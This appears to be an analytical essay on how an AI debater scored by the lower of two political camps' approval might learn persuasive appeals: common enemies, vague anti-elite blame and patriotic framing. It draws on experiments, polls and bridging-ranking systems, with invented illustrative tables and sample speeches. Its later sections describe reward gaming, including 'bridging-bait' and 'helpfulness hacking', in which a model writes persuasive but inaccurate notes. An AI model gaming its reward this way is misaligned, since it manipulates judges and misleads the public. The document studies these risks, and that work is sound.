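Jahani and colleagues got the result that least fits the common-enemy theory. Between October 2019 and January 2020, they recruited 1,670 Republicans and Democrats and gave each person one of three Reuters articles: a neutral one about ancient drawings found in South Africa, a patriotic one about Fourth of July celebrations, or one about Russia, Iran and China conspiring against the United States. Participants then estimated what percentage of recent immigrants had been to college, with extra pay for accuracy. Next they saw an estimate supposedly made by a member of the other party and could revise their own. The estimate actually came from a bot and was always about 50 points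 away from theirs.

After reading about the common enemy, Republicans moved significantly less towards the "Democrat" than Republicans in the control group did. Democrats showed no significant change. The patriotic article caused no such backlash in either party, so being reminded of the nation was not enough to produce it. In a final survey, Republicans who had read about the enemy felt more American than those in the control group but no closer to Democrats. Democrats who had read the same article felt less American.

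Then, on 3 January 2020, American forces killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani, and for some days war with Iran seemed possible. Republicans who took part after the killing moved even less towards the Democrat than those who took part before it, whichever article they had read. This second comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to take part before or after the killing, and the news coverage may have affected them in ways other than making Iran look like a common enemy.

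The experiment is valuable because it measures whether people revise a belief, which is closer to judging a debate than filling in a feeling thermometer is. Its result is also less damaging to common-enemy appeals than it looks. The bot produced its estimate by moving 50 points from the participant's own, so a Republican who ignored it was not necessarily passing up good information. The article about Iran and Russia was also unrelated to how many immigrants went to college. Debater A, by contrast, would attack the manufacturer as part of the case for a tariff on its panels, and would not be speaking as a member of a rival party.

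*Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick 2021) uses the historical record to test whether foreign threats bring American parties together. One study covered speeches in Congress since 1873 on 30 countries that had at some point triggered a security crisis for the United States. A computer program predicted each speaker's party from the words used, and more accurate predictions meant that the parties talked about the country more differently. In the early decades the parties sounded somewhat more alike during a crisis, but this pattern rested on a handful of cases before 1940 and later disappeared. Another study, of 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012, found that the two parties' ratings of the president moved closer together during a crisis by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Half of this effect was gone by the next survey, usually a week or two later.

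Myrick's third study was an experiment with 2,500 American adults in June 2019. Most read a warning about China based on real intelligence reports. The gap between their feelings towards the two parties was one to three points smaller than in the control group, too small a difference to rule out chance. Adding that China threatened American values made no significant difference either.

The same experiment found larger effects on what people thought of China, and these depended on who gave the warning. When nonpartisan experts gave it, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in how threatening they found China was about a third as large as in the control group. When the Trump administration gave the same warning, Republicans became more alarmed and Democrats did not, and the gap was twice as large as in the control group.

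*Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the US?* describes a similar experiment on more than 3,300 partisans in 2023, with an added version in which the warning came from the Biden administration. Feelings between the parties again did not improve. But Trump's name no longer drove the parties apart over China, probably because they already agreed. On a seven-point scale of how much of a threat China was, the Democratic average rose from 4.2 in the 2019 control group to 5.1 in 2023, and the Republican average rose from 4.7 to 5.7. Some of the rise may come from differences between the samples, because the two surveys recruited people through different companies.

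Even when a threat strengthens national feeling, it may not create warmth towards fellow citizens. Nicholas Sambanis and Amber Hye-Yon Lee (2025) exposed Americans to an external threat and tried to separate attachment to the nation from hostility to foreigners. According to PoliSciData's summary of their article, *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility*, national identification rose, but mostly as hostility towards the foreign group, and people's attachment to their own party generally did not fall. This is a poor outcome for anyone hoping to heal a divided country, but it might be good enough for Debater A, whose attack was meant to produce hostility to a foreign manufacturer.

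### Who counts as one of "us"

These failures may occur because the camps share the name of the wider group but disagree about what it stands for. Suppose Debater A reminds the judges that they are all citizens of one country. A left-wing judge may picture a good citizen as someone who protects workers and the climate, while a right-wing judge pictures someone who defends national industry and tradition. Each then sees the other camp as falling short. Social psychologists call this ingroup projection. Members of a smaller group treat their own typical qualities as the standard for the larger group, so their rivals look like inferior members of it.

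Democrats and Republicans differ over what makes someone truly American. *Can Democrats and Republicans like each other?* cites a survey in which 48% of Republicans, but only 25% of Democrats, thought being Christian was important to being truly American. For speaking English, the figures were 89% and 65%. The paper's own survey of 1,272 partisans, taken around the 2020 election, measured how strongly people identified as American and how much they liked the other party. Stronger identification went with more liking for the other party among people with a broad idea of who counts as American, but with less liking among those who thought a true American had to be Christian, English-speaking and born in the country. This held for both Democrats and Republicans. These are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if a debater heightened someone's national identity.

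Other shared identities can fail in the same way. Jahani and colleagues cite an experiment by Samara Klar in which Republican and Democratic women who thought about their common identity as women became more biased against each other's party. They also cite the psychologists Abraham Rutchick and Collette Eccleston, who warn that an appeal to a common identity is likely to backfire when it comes from a member of the other group and the groups disagree about what the identity means. An AI debater belongs to no party, so it may avoid this problem if judges see it the way people saw Myrick's nonpartisan experts. It may still face the problem if judges decide from its first few sentences that it is speaking for the other side.

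The other explanation follows from Heider's triangle. If each camp sees its rival as the enemy's friend, attacking the enemy makes the rival look worse. In a 2014 survey that Jahani and colleagues cite, 36% of Republicans saw the Democratic Party as a threat to the nation's well-being, and 27% of Democrats thought the same of the Republican Party. During the Iran crisis, prominent Republicans accused Democrats of mourning the dead general. A Republican who believed the accusation would have had no reason to feel closer to Democrats after reading about Iran.

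The same explanation might account for a difference between the two experiments that used an enemy article. In Jahani's study, Republicans turned away from Democrats, but in Kaiser and Seier's, the invasion article narrowed Republicans' gap in feelings by 6.2 degrees and had no effect on Democrats'. Perhaps Democrats remembered Russia's interference in the 2016 election on Donald Trump's behalf, and so did not see Republicans as allies against Russia. If so, each party responded worst to the enemy it associated with its rival.

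This explanation deserves some suspicion, partly because Kaiser and Seier thought of it after seeing the split. They also offer another, that supporters of the party out of power often rally more in a crisis because the president's own supporters have less room to increase their support. Jahani's article also named Russia, so if the association with Russia mattered this much, we might expect Democrats to have recoiled there too. Neither study reports asking participants which party they thought the enemy preferred.

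### Liking a rival and agreeing with one

Suppose Debater A's attack on the manufacturer makes the camps dislike each other more. Right-wing judges decide that the left has been protecting the manufacturer to keep panels cheap. Left-wing judges decide that the right's business friends have been profiting from its imports. Both camps now have a new reason to vote for the tariff, so support for A rises in both. A political psychology study would count the attack as a failure because it increased hostility between the camps, but the debater would still be rewarded for gaining support in both.

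This can happen because the judges vote separately, and none of them has to trust, help or learn from a judge in the other camp. Backlash between the camps would hurt the debater only if it affected the verdict, for instance if the panel discussed the case before voting, or if one camp came to see the tariff itself as the other camp's policy.

It is just as possible for people to warm to the other side without becoming easier to persuade. Levendusky's participants became about 5 degrees warmer towards the other party, but that doesn't imply that they would have accepted any more of its arguments. A left-wing judge can feel kindly towards a right-wing neighbour and still think that a tariff on solar panels is a bad idea. Warmth might help if a debater first had to overcome the suspicion that its answer belonged to the other side, but none of these experiments tested that.

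In the 2023 experiment on China, the warnings did not improve feelings between the parties, but they increased both parties' support for tougher policies towards China. One of these policies, reducing trade with China, is similar to a tariff on imported panels. When nonpartisan experts gave the warning, support for cutting trade rose by about 0.28 on a five-point scale among Democrats and about 0.07 among Republicans, after adjustment for people's backgrounds. Averaging the two parties gives an effect of 0.18, but taking the minimum gives 0.07, which is within the range of chance. Whether the warning came from Biden, Trump or the experts, the smaller of the two parties' shifts was only 0.06 to 0.09.

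Defenders of cross-group scoring can take a little comfort from these numbers. On the question closest to the tariff, invoking a foreign rival that both parties already saw as a threat gained almost nothing under the minimum. One reason is that Republicans were keener on cutting trade to begin with, so they perhaps had less room to move. The participants also read a short, dry summary of intelligence findings, and nobody had optimised its wording to win support. Some of the movement may have been reasonable, since the warning mentioned China's use of subsidies and trade policy to favour its own firms, which bears on whether to restrict trade.

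### Choosing the enemy

An experimenter usually picks one or two enemies, writes a message about them and measures the average effect. An AI debater can try many enemies during training and keep whatever wins, so a disappointing average in an experiment doesn't rule out that a debater could find an appeal that works.

Suppose that Debater A could build its attack around any of four enemies, each worth a certain number of points in each camp. (As before, the figures are invented, and the foreign manufacturer is worth the same 3 points as in the ten-sentence speech.)

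| Enemy that Debater A attacks | Left | Right | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil companies that gain when solar is slow to spread | 5 | −6 | −6 |
| Green groups that oppose the tariff | −7 | 4 | −7 |
| A foreign government that each camp links with the other | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The foreign manufacturer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of the four | 0 | 0 | −2.75 |

A researcher who tested all four and reported the average would find no effect in either camp, and might conclude that common-enemy appeals don't work. The appeals would look even worse if scored by the minimum. But a debater rewarded by the minimum would soon stop mentioning the oil companies, the green groups and the foreign government, because attacking an enemy that divides the camps lowers its score. It would keep attacking the manufacturer, which doesn't divide them and so carries no penalty.

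The gain from choosing the best appeal grows with the number of appeals and with how much their effects differ. If the true effects of 25 appeals under the minimum are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will on average be worth about 2 points. Redekopp, Cashman and colleagues (2022) compared 25 interventions against anti-democratic attitudes in a single study of 32,059 American partisans. A debater could use the top of such a ranking and ignore the rest.

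Jahani and colleagues pretested 43 candidate articles, looking for ones that produced the intended prime in both parties. They did not look for the enemy that made Republicans and Democrats most willing to agree. If they had, they might have chosen a different article and found a different result.

*Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) reports that vivid descriptions of a foreign threat did not by themselves reduce polarization among Americans, but did when participants also learned that policymakers in both parties agreed about the threat. But participants also became more willing to break norms on the use of force against China. A debater could discover this combination without knowing the theory. If judges responded better to attacks on the manufacturer that quoted a senator from each party, training would favour such attacks.

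All this assumes that some appeals work better than others. If none of the 25 worked, the apparent winner would just have been lucky with its judges and wouldn't help the debater with the next panel. The conflicting experiments don't prove that the appeals differ, because small studies of a small effect often disagree by chance. The best evidence comes from comparisons within single randomized experiments. In Myrick's, the same facts about China drew the parties together or pushed them apart depending on whose name was on the report. In Jahani's, the enemy article put Republicans off, while the Fourth of July article did not.

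The enemy must also be relevant to the question and one that both camps are willing to blame. An enemy unconnected to solar panels would confuse the judges more than persuade them. On some questions, every plausible enemy is a friend of one camp or the other. In a debate on abortion, for example, it is hard to think of an enemy both camps would gladly blame. A common enemy is unusually easy to find in the tariff debate, because a tax on imports always involves a foreign producer that debaters can attack.

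## Which shared biases could persuade both camps of the same claim?

Debater A could appeal to both camps at once by attacking the foreign manufacturer or the executives who moved factory work abroad, or by praising the country as a nation of builders. Polls measure how many people in each camp already hold the attitudes behind these appeals, but not whether invoking those attitudes changes anyone's mind about a tariff. Experiments can test that, but there are fewer of them, and many report only an average across all participants. Most of the evidence is American.

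### A foreign rival

In an American debate about solar panels, the rival would be China, which is unpopular in both parties. Silver and Clancy (2026), in *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, report that 18% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats had a favourable view of the country in March 2026. According to Pew Research Center's *Negative Views of China Have Softened Slightly Among Americans*, people named China most often when asked in 2025 which country posed the top threat to the United States.

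The parties disagree about what sort of rival China is. When Pew asked in January 2026 whether China was an enemy, a competitor or a partner, 44% of Republicans chose enemy. Only 14% of Democrats did, half their 2024 share, while 72% chose competitor. Republicans also differed by age, with 55% of those aged 50 or over choosing enemy, against 32% of younger ones. A speech that calls China an enemy would suit an older right-wing judge but might seem overheated to a left-wing one. Calling China a competitor is safer but may not move anyone much.

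Third Way's *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (2026) suggests that the milder wording may work better. The think tank, which advises Democrats, ran focus groups in which the most effective messages on geopolitics tied foreign policy to economic security, American manufacturing and technological leadership. A solar tariff relates to all three. But focus groups show which messages people like, and those may not be the ones that change their minds.

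The most relevant experiment is still the 2023 test of warnings about China. The warnings gained almost nothing under the minimum on the question of cutting trade. That result may be out of date, because 27% of Democrats called China an enemy in spring 2023, almost twice the share in January 2026. The same warning might now move Democrats further because they start out less worried, or it might move them less because they find it harder to believe.

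A foreign cue can also have no effect on persuasion. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot over three rounds. Half the participants read that it was DiscoveryAI, built by an American company, and the rest read that it was ZhengheAI, built by a Chinese company. Both groups debated GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against the participant's view. The topic was either whether national security requires some government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

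The chatbot was persuasive under both names. On a scale where 100 meant full agreement with the chatbot's side, participants moved from an average of 25 to 36. The label made no significant difference, even though before the conversation participants thought the "Chinese" chatbot less honest and well-meaning than the "American" one, but no less competent. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 0.28 standard deviations, though not a smaller one. Participants had noticed the label, since the analysis excluded anyone who couldn't recall the chatbot's name and country.

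This suggests that not every mention of China will move people. It doesn't show that Debater A's attack would fail, because A blames a foreigner, whereas the experiment tested a foreign speaker on topics that had little to do with China. Party labels may matter more than national ones. When another group of researchers warned Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it became 28% less effective at correcting their misconceptions about economic policy.

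### Distrust of elites

The camps agree more about elites than about China. In a December 2025 YouGov poll, 82% of Americans agreed that elites are out of touch with everyday life, and 91% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans agreed that the rich and powerful have captured political institutions. A week later, YouGov (2026) found that 91% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans thought the rich had too much political power. They agreed less about policy, with 85% of Democrats but only 39% of Republicans thinking billionaires paid too little tax.

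An anti-elite appeal, which sets ordinary people against a powerful few, also needs a group that its audience identifies with. Many people in both parties already see themselves as working class. In Pew Research Center's *Who Sees Themselves as Working Class?*, 67% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats said the term described them well.

The widest test of whether such appeals persuade people took place in early 2017, in 14 European countries and Israel. More than 7,000 people read a short news item predicting that their money would soon buy less. One version gave only the facts. The others described the country's hard-working citizens as victims and blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the economy would decline and that policy had to change to protect people's purchasing power.

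Blaming politicians raised agreement by 0.079 points, or about 6% of a standard deviation. Blaming immigrants lowered it by 0.118 points, although the researchers had expected it to raise agreement. They suggest that readers found the accusation far-fetched and argued with it, or that some agreed but didn't want to admit it. Blaming both groups worked no better than blaming one. Neither attack was more persuasive to people who felt that others always got more than their fair share, contrary to another of the researchers' predictions.

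Even the small gain from blaming politicians is hard to interpret. Every version that blamed someone also praised the nation's citizens, so some of the effect may have come from the praise. Results for individual countries were less consistent than the average. The persuasion figures also combine left and right, so they can't show how the lower of two camps' scores would have changed.

Hameleers, Schmuck and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Populist Identity Framing on Populist Attitudes Across Europe*, give part of the missing breakdown. They found that anti-elite messages made people more hostile to elites in general only if they had less education or were at the extremes of the left-right scale. That would suit a debater whose judges came from both extremes, but a judge could become angrier at politicians without changing their mind about the economy.

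A larger and more recent British experiment is less encouraging for Debater A. Kollberg, Lauderdale and Wratil (2025), in *Winning Votes and Changing Minds*, showed about 9,000 people a made-up candidate arguing for or against a policy on one of nine issues. Some arguments used populist rhetoric, praising "the people" and condemning "the establishment". Participants gave their view of the issue before and after reading the argument. On average, populist arguments changed people's views no more than the others did.

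Populist arguments worked better than ordinary ones on people already inclined to vote for the candidate and much worse on people who were not, a difference the average doesn't show. If judges treat a debater as they would a candidate, the appeal will fail in any camp that distrusts the speaker, and so it will fail when the lowest camp's rating sets the score.

Populist arguments also made people think less of the candidate, except those who already held strongly populist views. Judges in an AI debate choose a winner, so a judge who found an attack on elites convincing could still vote for the other side if the attack made them think less of the debater.

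American tests of anti-corporate messages look better for Debater A, but they come from groups that want such messages to succeed. *Kitchen Table Populism Wins*, from the Center for Working-Class Politics, describes a June 2026 survey that tested messages for Democratic candidates. The best of the populist messages got a net positive response even from Republicans. The Nation (2026) reported that all seven populist messages beat both Republican messages in the test, some narrowly. The populist messages contrasted thriving economic elites with struggling ordinary people and promised remedies such as higher taxes on corporations and billionaires. Their success may owe as much to the remedies as to the villains. A net positive response from Republicans also doesn't mean the message changed any Republican's mind.

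Jacobin's *Economic Populism Has Broad Appeal in the Rust Belt* (2025), an earlier survey by the same group, reports that Democratic candidates in Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania did worse than independents when both delivered the same populist message. An AI debater might share the independents' advantage if judges saw it as independent.

### Who "the elite" are

High agreement that elites are out of touch may overstate how much the camps have in common, because the statement doesn't name anyone, and two people can agree with it while thinking of different elites. *How populist attitudes scales fail to capture support for populists in power* points out that survey questions often leave people to interpret "the elite" as they see fit.

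For *Ossoffism and the GOP's elite problem*, the polling firm Focaldata asked Americans which party various types of people would vote for. Respondents placed billionaires with the Republicans by 48% to 11% and chief executives by 41% to 12%, but journalists with the Democrats by 35% to 9% and academics by 33% to 10%. So judges from both camps can hear "the elite" and picture a villain from the other side, such as a billionaire for a left-wing judge or a professor for a right-wing one.

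Democrats and Republicans accordingly feel differently about journalists and public-school teachers. In May 2026, YouGov asked whether each of 40 groups should have more power or less, for *How much power do billionaires and workers have*. Among Democrats, the share wanting journalists to have more power exceeded the share wanting them to have less by 32 points. Republicans favored less power for journalists by 44 points. Democrats favored more power for public-school teachers by 63 points, while Republicans favored less by 10.

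The camps may disagree about whether there is a single elite. For a doctoral thesis, Dinsmore interviewed 36 people recruited from political parties of the left, right and centre in one region of England. Left-wing participants described one close-knit establishment at the top of society, while conservatives and liberals described a looser collection of powerful groups.

Some villains are common to both sides, however. In the May poll, Democrats and Republicans alike tended to want less power for bankers, technology executives and Hollywood executives. When Navigator Research (2026) asked which groups had too much influence on politics, Republicans outside Donald Trump's MAGA movement worried most about chief executives (39%) and wealthy donors (36%). Debater A could therefore name certain targets without losing either camp, but it might do better not to name any. In invented figures:

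| Whom Debater A blames for factory closures | Left | Right | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Officials and academics | −4 | 5 | −4 |
| "The people at the top" | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The vague phrase persuades each camp slightly less than naming that camp's favourite villain does, but the lower of its two camp scores is much higher than that of any alternative. It lets each judge supply a villain and offends nobody, unlike a pair of opposite partisan cues. Both camps then approve the same sentence while blaming different people, and their scores don't show the difference.

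A study by the political scientist Fabian Neuner suggests that vague wording can avoid sounding partisan. *Populist appeals often signal ideology, even when no policies are mentioned* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Neuner showed people descriptions of made-up politicians and asked what the politicians probably stood for. In the United States, an attack on "corrupt elites" made a politician seem anti-elite but gave no consistent impression of their policies. In Britain, the same words made people expect stricter immigration policies, so whether a phrase acts as a partisan cue can depend on the country.

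### National identity

Whether Americans share a national identity depends on the poll question. In Navigator Research's *America at 250* (2026), 83% of Democrats and 99% of MAGA Republicans said that being American was important to their personal identity. In both groups, fewer said the same of politics. But in Gallup's *American Pride Falls to 25-Year Record Low*, from June 2026, 93% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats were extremely or very proud to be American. Marist Poll's *America 250, July 2026* (2026) found that 93% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats were proud. Marist's Democratic figure is probably higher because it included people who were simply "proud", while Gallup's left out the "moderately proud".

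A debater can assume that left-wing judges care about their country, but not that they are currently proud of it. It may be safest to appeal to something specific about the country. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the five things that made them proudest to be American, 61% of Democrats and 62% of MAGA Republicans included the country's rights and freedoms. Other choices split the parties. The military was picked by 62% of MAGA Republicans and 22% of Democrats, and diversity by 14% of MAGA Republicans and 51% of Democrats.

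Patriotic wording can also seem partisan. In Neuner's study, politicians who spoke of "the American people" seemed more conservative than politicians who didn't, even though the descriptions mentioned no policies. The effect weakened when participants also learned the politician's party. An AI debater has no party label to correct the impression, so a left-wing judge might conclude from a patriotic line that the speech was not meant for people like them.

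Most experiments on whether patriotic appeals persuade people are about climate change. Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden (2016) gave Americans a message that presented protecting the environment as a patriotic duty. Conservatives became more favourable to environmental protection, but liberals' views did not change. When a debater's score is the lower of the two camps' ratings, an appeal that persuades only conservatives won't raise the score unless theirs is the lower rating. The message also appealed to respect for authority and the purity of nature, so patriotism may not explain the whole effect.

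Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. One was a message that climate action was patriotic and would protect the nation's way of life. All the effects were small, and mostly limited to people who already accepted that climate change was a problem. Asking people to write a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6 percentage points.

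The patriotic message did better in the United States, where Mason, Vlasceanu and Jost (2024) found that it raised support for climate policies among both liberals and conservatives. Results in other countries were mixed. This is the clearest case of one shared-identity appeal moving both sides towards the same policy. But a patriotic argument for climate action may surprise a conservative, whereas one for a tariff would not. Liberals also mostly supported climate policies already, while a left-wing judge may be undecided about the tariff.

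### One tariff argument, three ways

To see how little an appeal has to add, suppose Debater A has two facts about the solar tariff and dresses them up in different ways. Bold marks the evidence and italics mark the appeal. (The figures are invented.)

A version based on a foreign rival:

> **Eighty per cent of our panels come from** *a rival that would love to see us in the dark*. **The tariff would save 4,000 factory jobs and add 6% to the price of a rooftop system.** *Let's not hand them the switch.*

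A version based on distrust of elites:

> **Eighty per cent of our panels come from abroad**, *because the people at the top got rich selling us out*. **The tariff would save 4,000 factory jobs and add 6% to the price of a rooftop system.** *They will never have to look for work in a town without a factory.*

A version based on national identity:

> **Eighty per cent of our panels come from abroad**, *but we have always been a nation of builders*. **The tariff would save 4,000 factory jobs and add 6% to the price of a rooftop system.** *A proud country makes its own light.*

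Without the italicized words, the three versions give almost the same information, and a reasonable judge could still vote either way. An experimenter could show each version to one group of judges and only the facts to another. Any extra support for the tariff would come from the italicized words.

The two kinds of wording are not perfectly distinct. Depending on a hostile country for panels is riskier than depending on an ally, so the word "rival" is somewhat informative, and appealing to it may sometimes be legitimate. That people at the top got rich by selling the country out is a causal claim, and Debater B could ask for names and figures. B would find it harder to answer "a nation of builders", which is too vague to refute.

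### Which appeal has the best evidence?

In a debate about trade, appeals against a foreign rival have the best evidence of persuading both camps. The warnings about China made both parties favour tougher policies, and the experiment measured support for a policy much like a tariff. But the lower party's shift on that policy was too small to distinguish from chance, and Democrats have since become much less likely to call China an enemy.

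National identity is a close second. Its best result is arguably stronger than the first choice's, because liberals and conservatives both moved towards the same policies, but those policies concerned the climate, not tariffs. The earlier experiment moved only conservatives, and patriotic wording can itself sound conservative in the United States. Someone who cares less about how closely the experiments resemble a tariff debate could reasonably rank national identity first.

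Distrust of elites ranks last, although it would rank first on polling alone. The 15-country experiment found a very small gain but didn't separate the camps, and the British experiment found no gain on average. The American message tests didn't isolate the attack on elites from the promises that came with it. But none of these experiments was designed to find the phrase that would most raise the lower of the two camps' scores.

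## What happens when AI output is selected for approval across camps?

Training an AI debater under cross-group scoring would mean searching for whatever most raises the lower of the two camps' scores. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that does this, or one that scores finished debates by how well they persuade rival political camps. Debate researchers mostly use a single judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, scored debaters by how often an AI judge picked their answers to reading-comprehension questions. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) had three AI judges from different companies decide the same 20 policy debates, but the judges did not represent political camps.

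*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* describes an experiment that came closer, in which Rahman and colleagues used human judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and climate change. They wanted to know whether debate could lead biased judges to the truth, not whether one debater could win over both kinds of judge.

The available evidence therefore comes from systems that partly resemble cross-group scoring, such as bridging-based ranking on social media, and from experiments on AI persuasiveness and on how AI debaters respond to a judge's known views.

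### Cat videos and shared prejudices

Most social media feeds favour posts that attract clicks and replies, which encourages people to write sensational ones. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) presents bridging-based ranking as the alternative, which aims to increase understanding and trust across divides. Platforms can't measure trust post by post, so they usually use approval from people who normally disagree, called diverse approval, as a proxy.

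The idea has had modest success. YourView, a discussion site that ran in Australia before the 2013 federal election, gave contributors more credibility when their comments won support from people on the other side of the issue. Meta added a similar signal to its ranking of Facebook comments in 2021. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), the company's internal experiments had found less polarizing content and fewer views of bullying comments. Total comment views rose by 0.69%, so the change did not drive people away.

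Ovadya and Thorburn expected that people would try to game such a system, and they listed "What would 'bridging-bait' content look like?" as an open question. Their paper contains two possible answers. One is the cat video, which nearly everyone likes but which does nothing for political understanding. The other is a post that attacks a disadvantaged minority, which could win diverse approval because some people on the left and some on the right share a prejudice against that group. Ovadya and Thorburn concluded that designers may need to limit which kinds of bridging they reward.

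An attack on the foreign panel manufacturer is the second kind of bait. Whether a debater would learn to use it depends partly on how easily people and AI systems adapt to a score based on approval from diverse groups.

### How contributors adapted

Until 28 February 2022, Twitter labelled a Community Note helpful if a large enough majority of raters said it was. It then switched to its bridging algorithm and used a banner to tell contributors that majority rule no longer decided a note's status. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the switch.

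Before it, contributors formed two opposing blocs that rated each other's notes down. Afterwards, a measure of how cleanly contributors divided into two hostile groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65, and the viewpoints that the algorithm inferred for contributors and notes became less polarized. The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, but these followed party lines less closely. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the rise came from another of the platform's rules, which requires new contributors to build up a record of ratings that match the eventual consensus before they may write notes. Spotting a flaw in a bad note is a quicker way to do this than checking the sources of a good one.

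This is roughly what cross-group scoring is supposed to do to partisan cues. The study shows no sign that contributors replaced these cues with appeals to shared biases, which would be more worrying. Contributors seem to have become less partisan without getting much better at pleasing everyone. The algorithm's helpfulness score, which combines a note's merit with any bias that all the raters share, did not change significantly.

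It is less clear whether the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period and gave the later ones a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance. The new algorithm also left more notes without a verdict than majority rule had.

This evidence is observational, and the platform was growing and changing at the same time. The same pattern appeared among contributors who were active in both periods, so an influx of new people can't fully explain it. It is a larger problem that the result may not carry over to AI debaters, because an AI system can try thousands of versions to find out what raters like, while a volunteer who writes a few notes a month gets little practice at this.

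### Choosing from a hundred drafts

De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, built an AI system that tries many versions of a note. They built it because 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never got one that a broad enough mix of raters found helpful. For each post, a language model wrote 100 new drafts by combining the existing proposals. A second model, trained on about two million real ratings, predicted how a random jury of Community Notes users would rate each draft. The system ran these predictions through the bridging algorithm and chose the highest-scoring draft.

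Participants compared the winning drafts with the best existing notes on 100 posts and preferred the AI drafts 75.2% of the time. Some of that success came from the language model's ability to write a good summary, so De and colleagues also compared the winners with AI summaries that had not gone through the jury. People found the winners more helpful 61.5% of the time, so choosing drafts by predicted approval also contributed.

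Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine applies a similar method to political discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which up to five people each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts several statements of the group's common ground, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The machine then holds a simulated election and shows the group the winner. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election was the main reason people endorsed the statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators.

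An earlier version of the system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), drafted 16 statements and chose the one with the highest predicted average approval. Its choices also did better than the alternatives among the people in each group who agreed least. Tessler and colleagues mention a variant based only on the most dissenting participant, which is the minimum rule applied to individuals instead of camps.

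These systems show that AI can search for text that a mixed audience will approve of, even when the audience's approval is only predicted. They do not show that the search finds common enemies. Participants in the Habermas Machine's groups were asking for a fair account of their shared views, as were the people who approved of balanced answers in the study by Stray and colleagues. The groups did become less divided after using the machine, so some participants changed their minds, but the machine was not being used to promote a side.

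*Supernotes* also filtered drafts before the jury saw them, removing any that used non-neutral language or contained speculation or opinion. The filter would probably have removed a draft that called a foreign manufacturer wicked, even if the jury would have liked it. A debate could hardly use the same filter, because a debater's job is to argue for one side.

### AI notes in front of real raters

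X now lets outside developers submit AI-written notes, which are labeled as AI-written. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) used this feature to test an AI writer on the platform. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the AI writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts that users had flagged. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Altogether, the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

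The system first searched the web and X for evidence, with an instruction to look for sources from across the political spectrum. It then decided whether the post needed a note, wrote one and checked it for opinionated phrasing. Li and Bakker improved the system by reading its output and correcting the faults they noticed, not by training it on ratings.

They divided the raters into left, neutral and right according to past ratings, and counted a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The following averages come from adding up the coefficients in their statistical model:

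| Raters | Human-written notes | AI-written notes | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
| Right | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get better ratings across the political spectrum. That is true of the averages, but on the right the advantage is so small that it may be zero. Another version of their model, which treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, puts the point at which the advantage disappears at about 0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left. (Raters count as right-leaning above 0.15 and left-leaning below −0.15.)

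Cross-group scoring would therefore give the AI writer little advantage over human writers. AI notes beat human notes by about 0.05 when we average the left and right ratings, but by 0.01 when we take the lower of the two. Left and right ratings also differed more for AI notes than for human ones. This may be partly because the AI writer cited Reuters, the BBC and CNN more often than people did, and right-leaning raters may trust these outlets less. Li and Bakker did not test this explanation.

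Their comparison of published notes is harder to interpret. Only 13% of the AI notes reached the status needed for public display, compared with 18% of the human ones. But the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18).

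Raters could also attach tags to explain their verdicts. They were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources (58% against 51%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). This is encouraging because it suggests that an AI system can gain approval through evidence and a neutral tone. Among the complaints that set AI notes apart, the most common was that they were unnecessary. The system sometimes took a joke literally and corrected it.

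Still, Li and Bakker had instructed the system to be neutral and well sourced, so its notes show what raters think of such writing, but not what a system would write if its only instruction were to get the highest score.

### Training on the ratings

That is the prospect raised by the proposal from Li and colleagues to use the predicted bridging score as a training reward. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback, or RLCF. Nobody appears to have published a model trained in this way on Community Notes ratings. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for something else, training a model to predict which of two papers will attract more citations.)

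Li and colleagues think helpfulness hacking, in which a model writes persuasive but inaccurate notes, may become a greater danger as models improve, because a more capable model can assemble credible-looking evidence for almost any claim. A rater who checks the links will find that they exist but may not notice that they don't support the conclusion.

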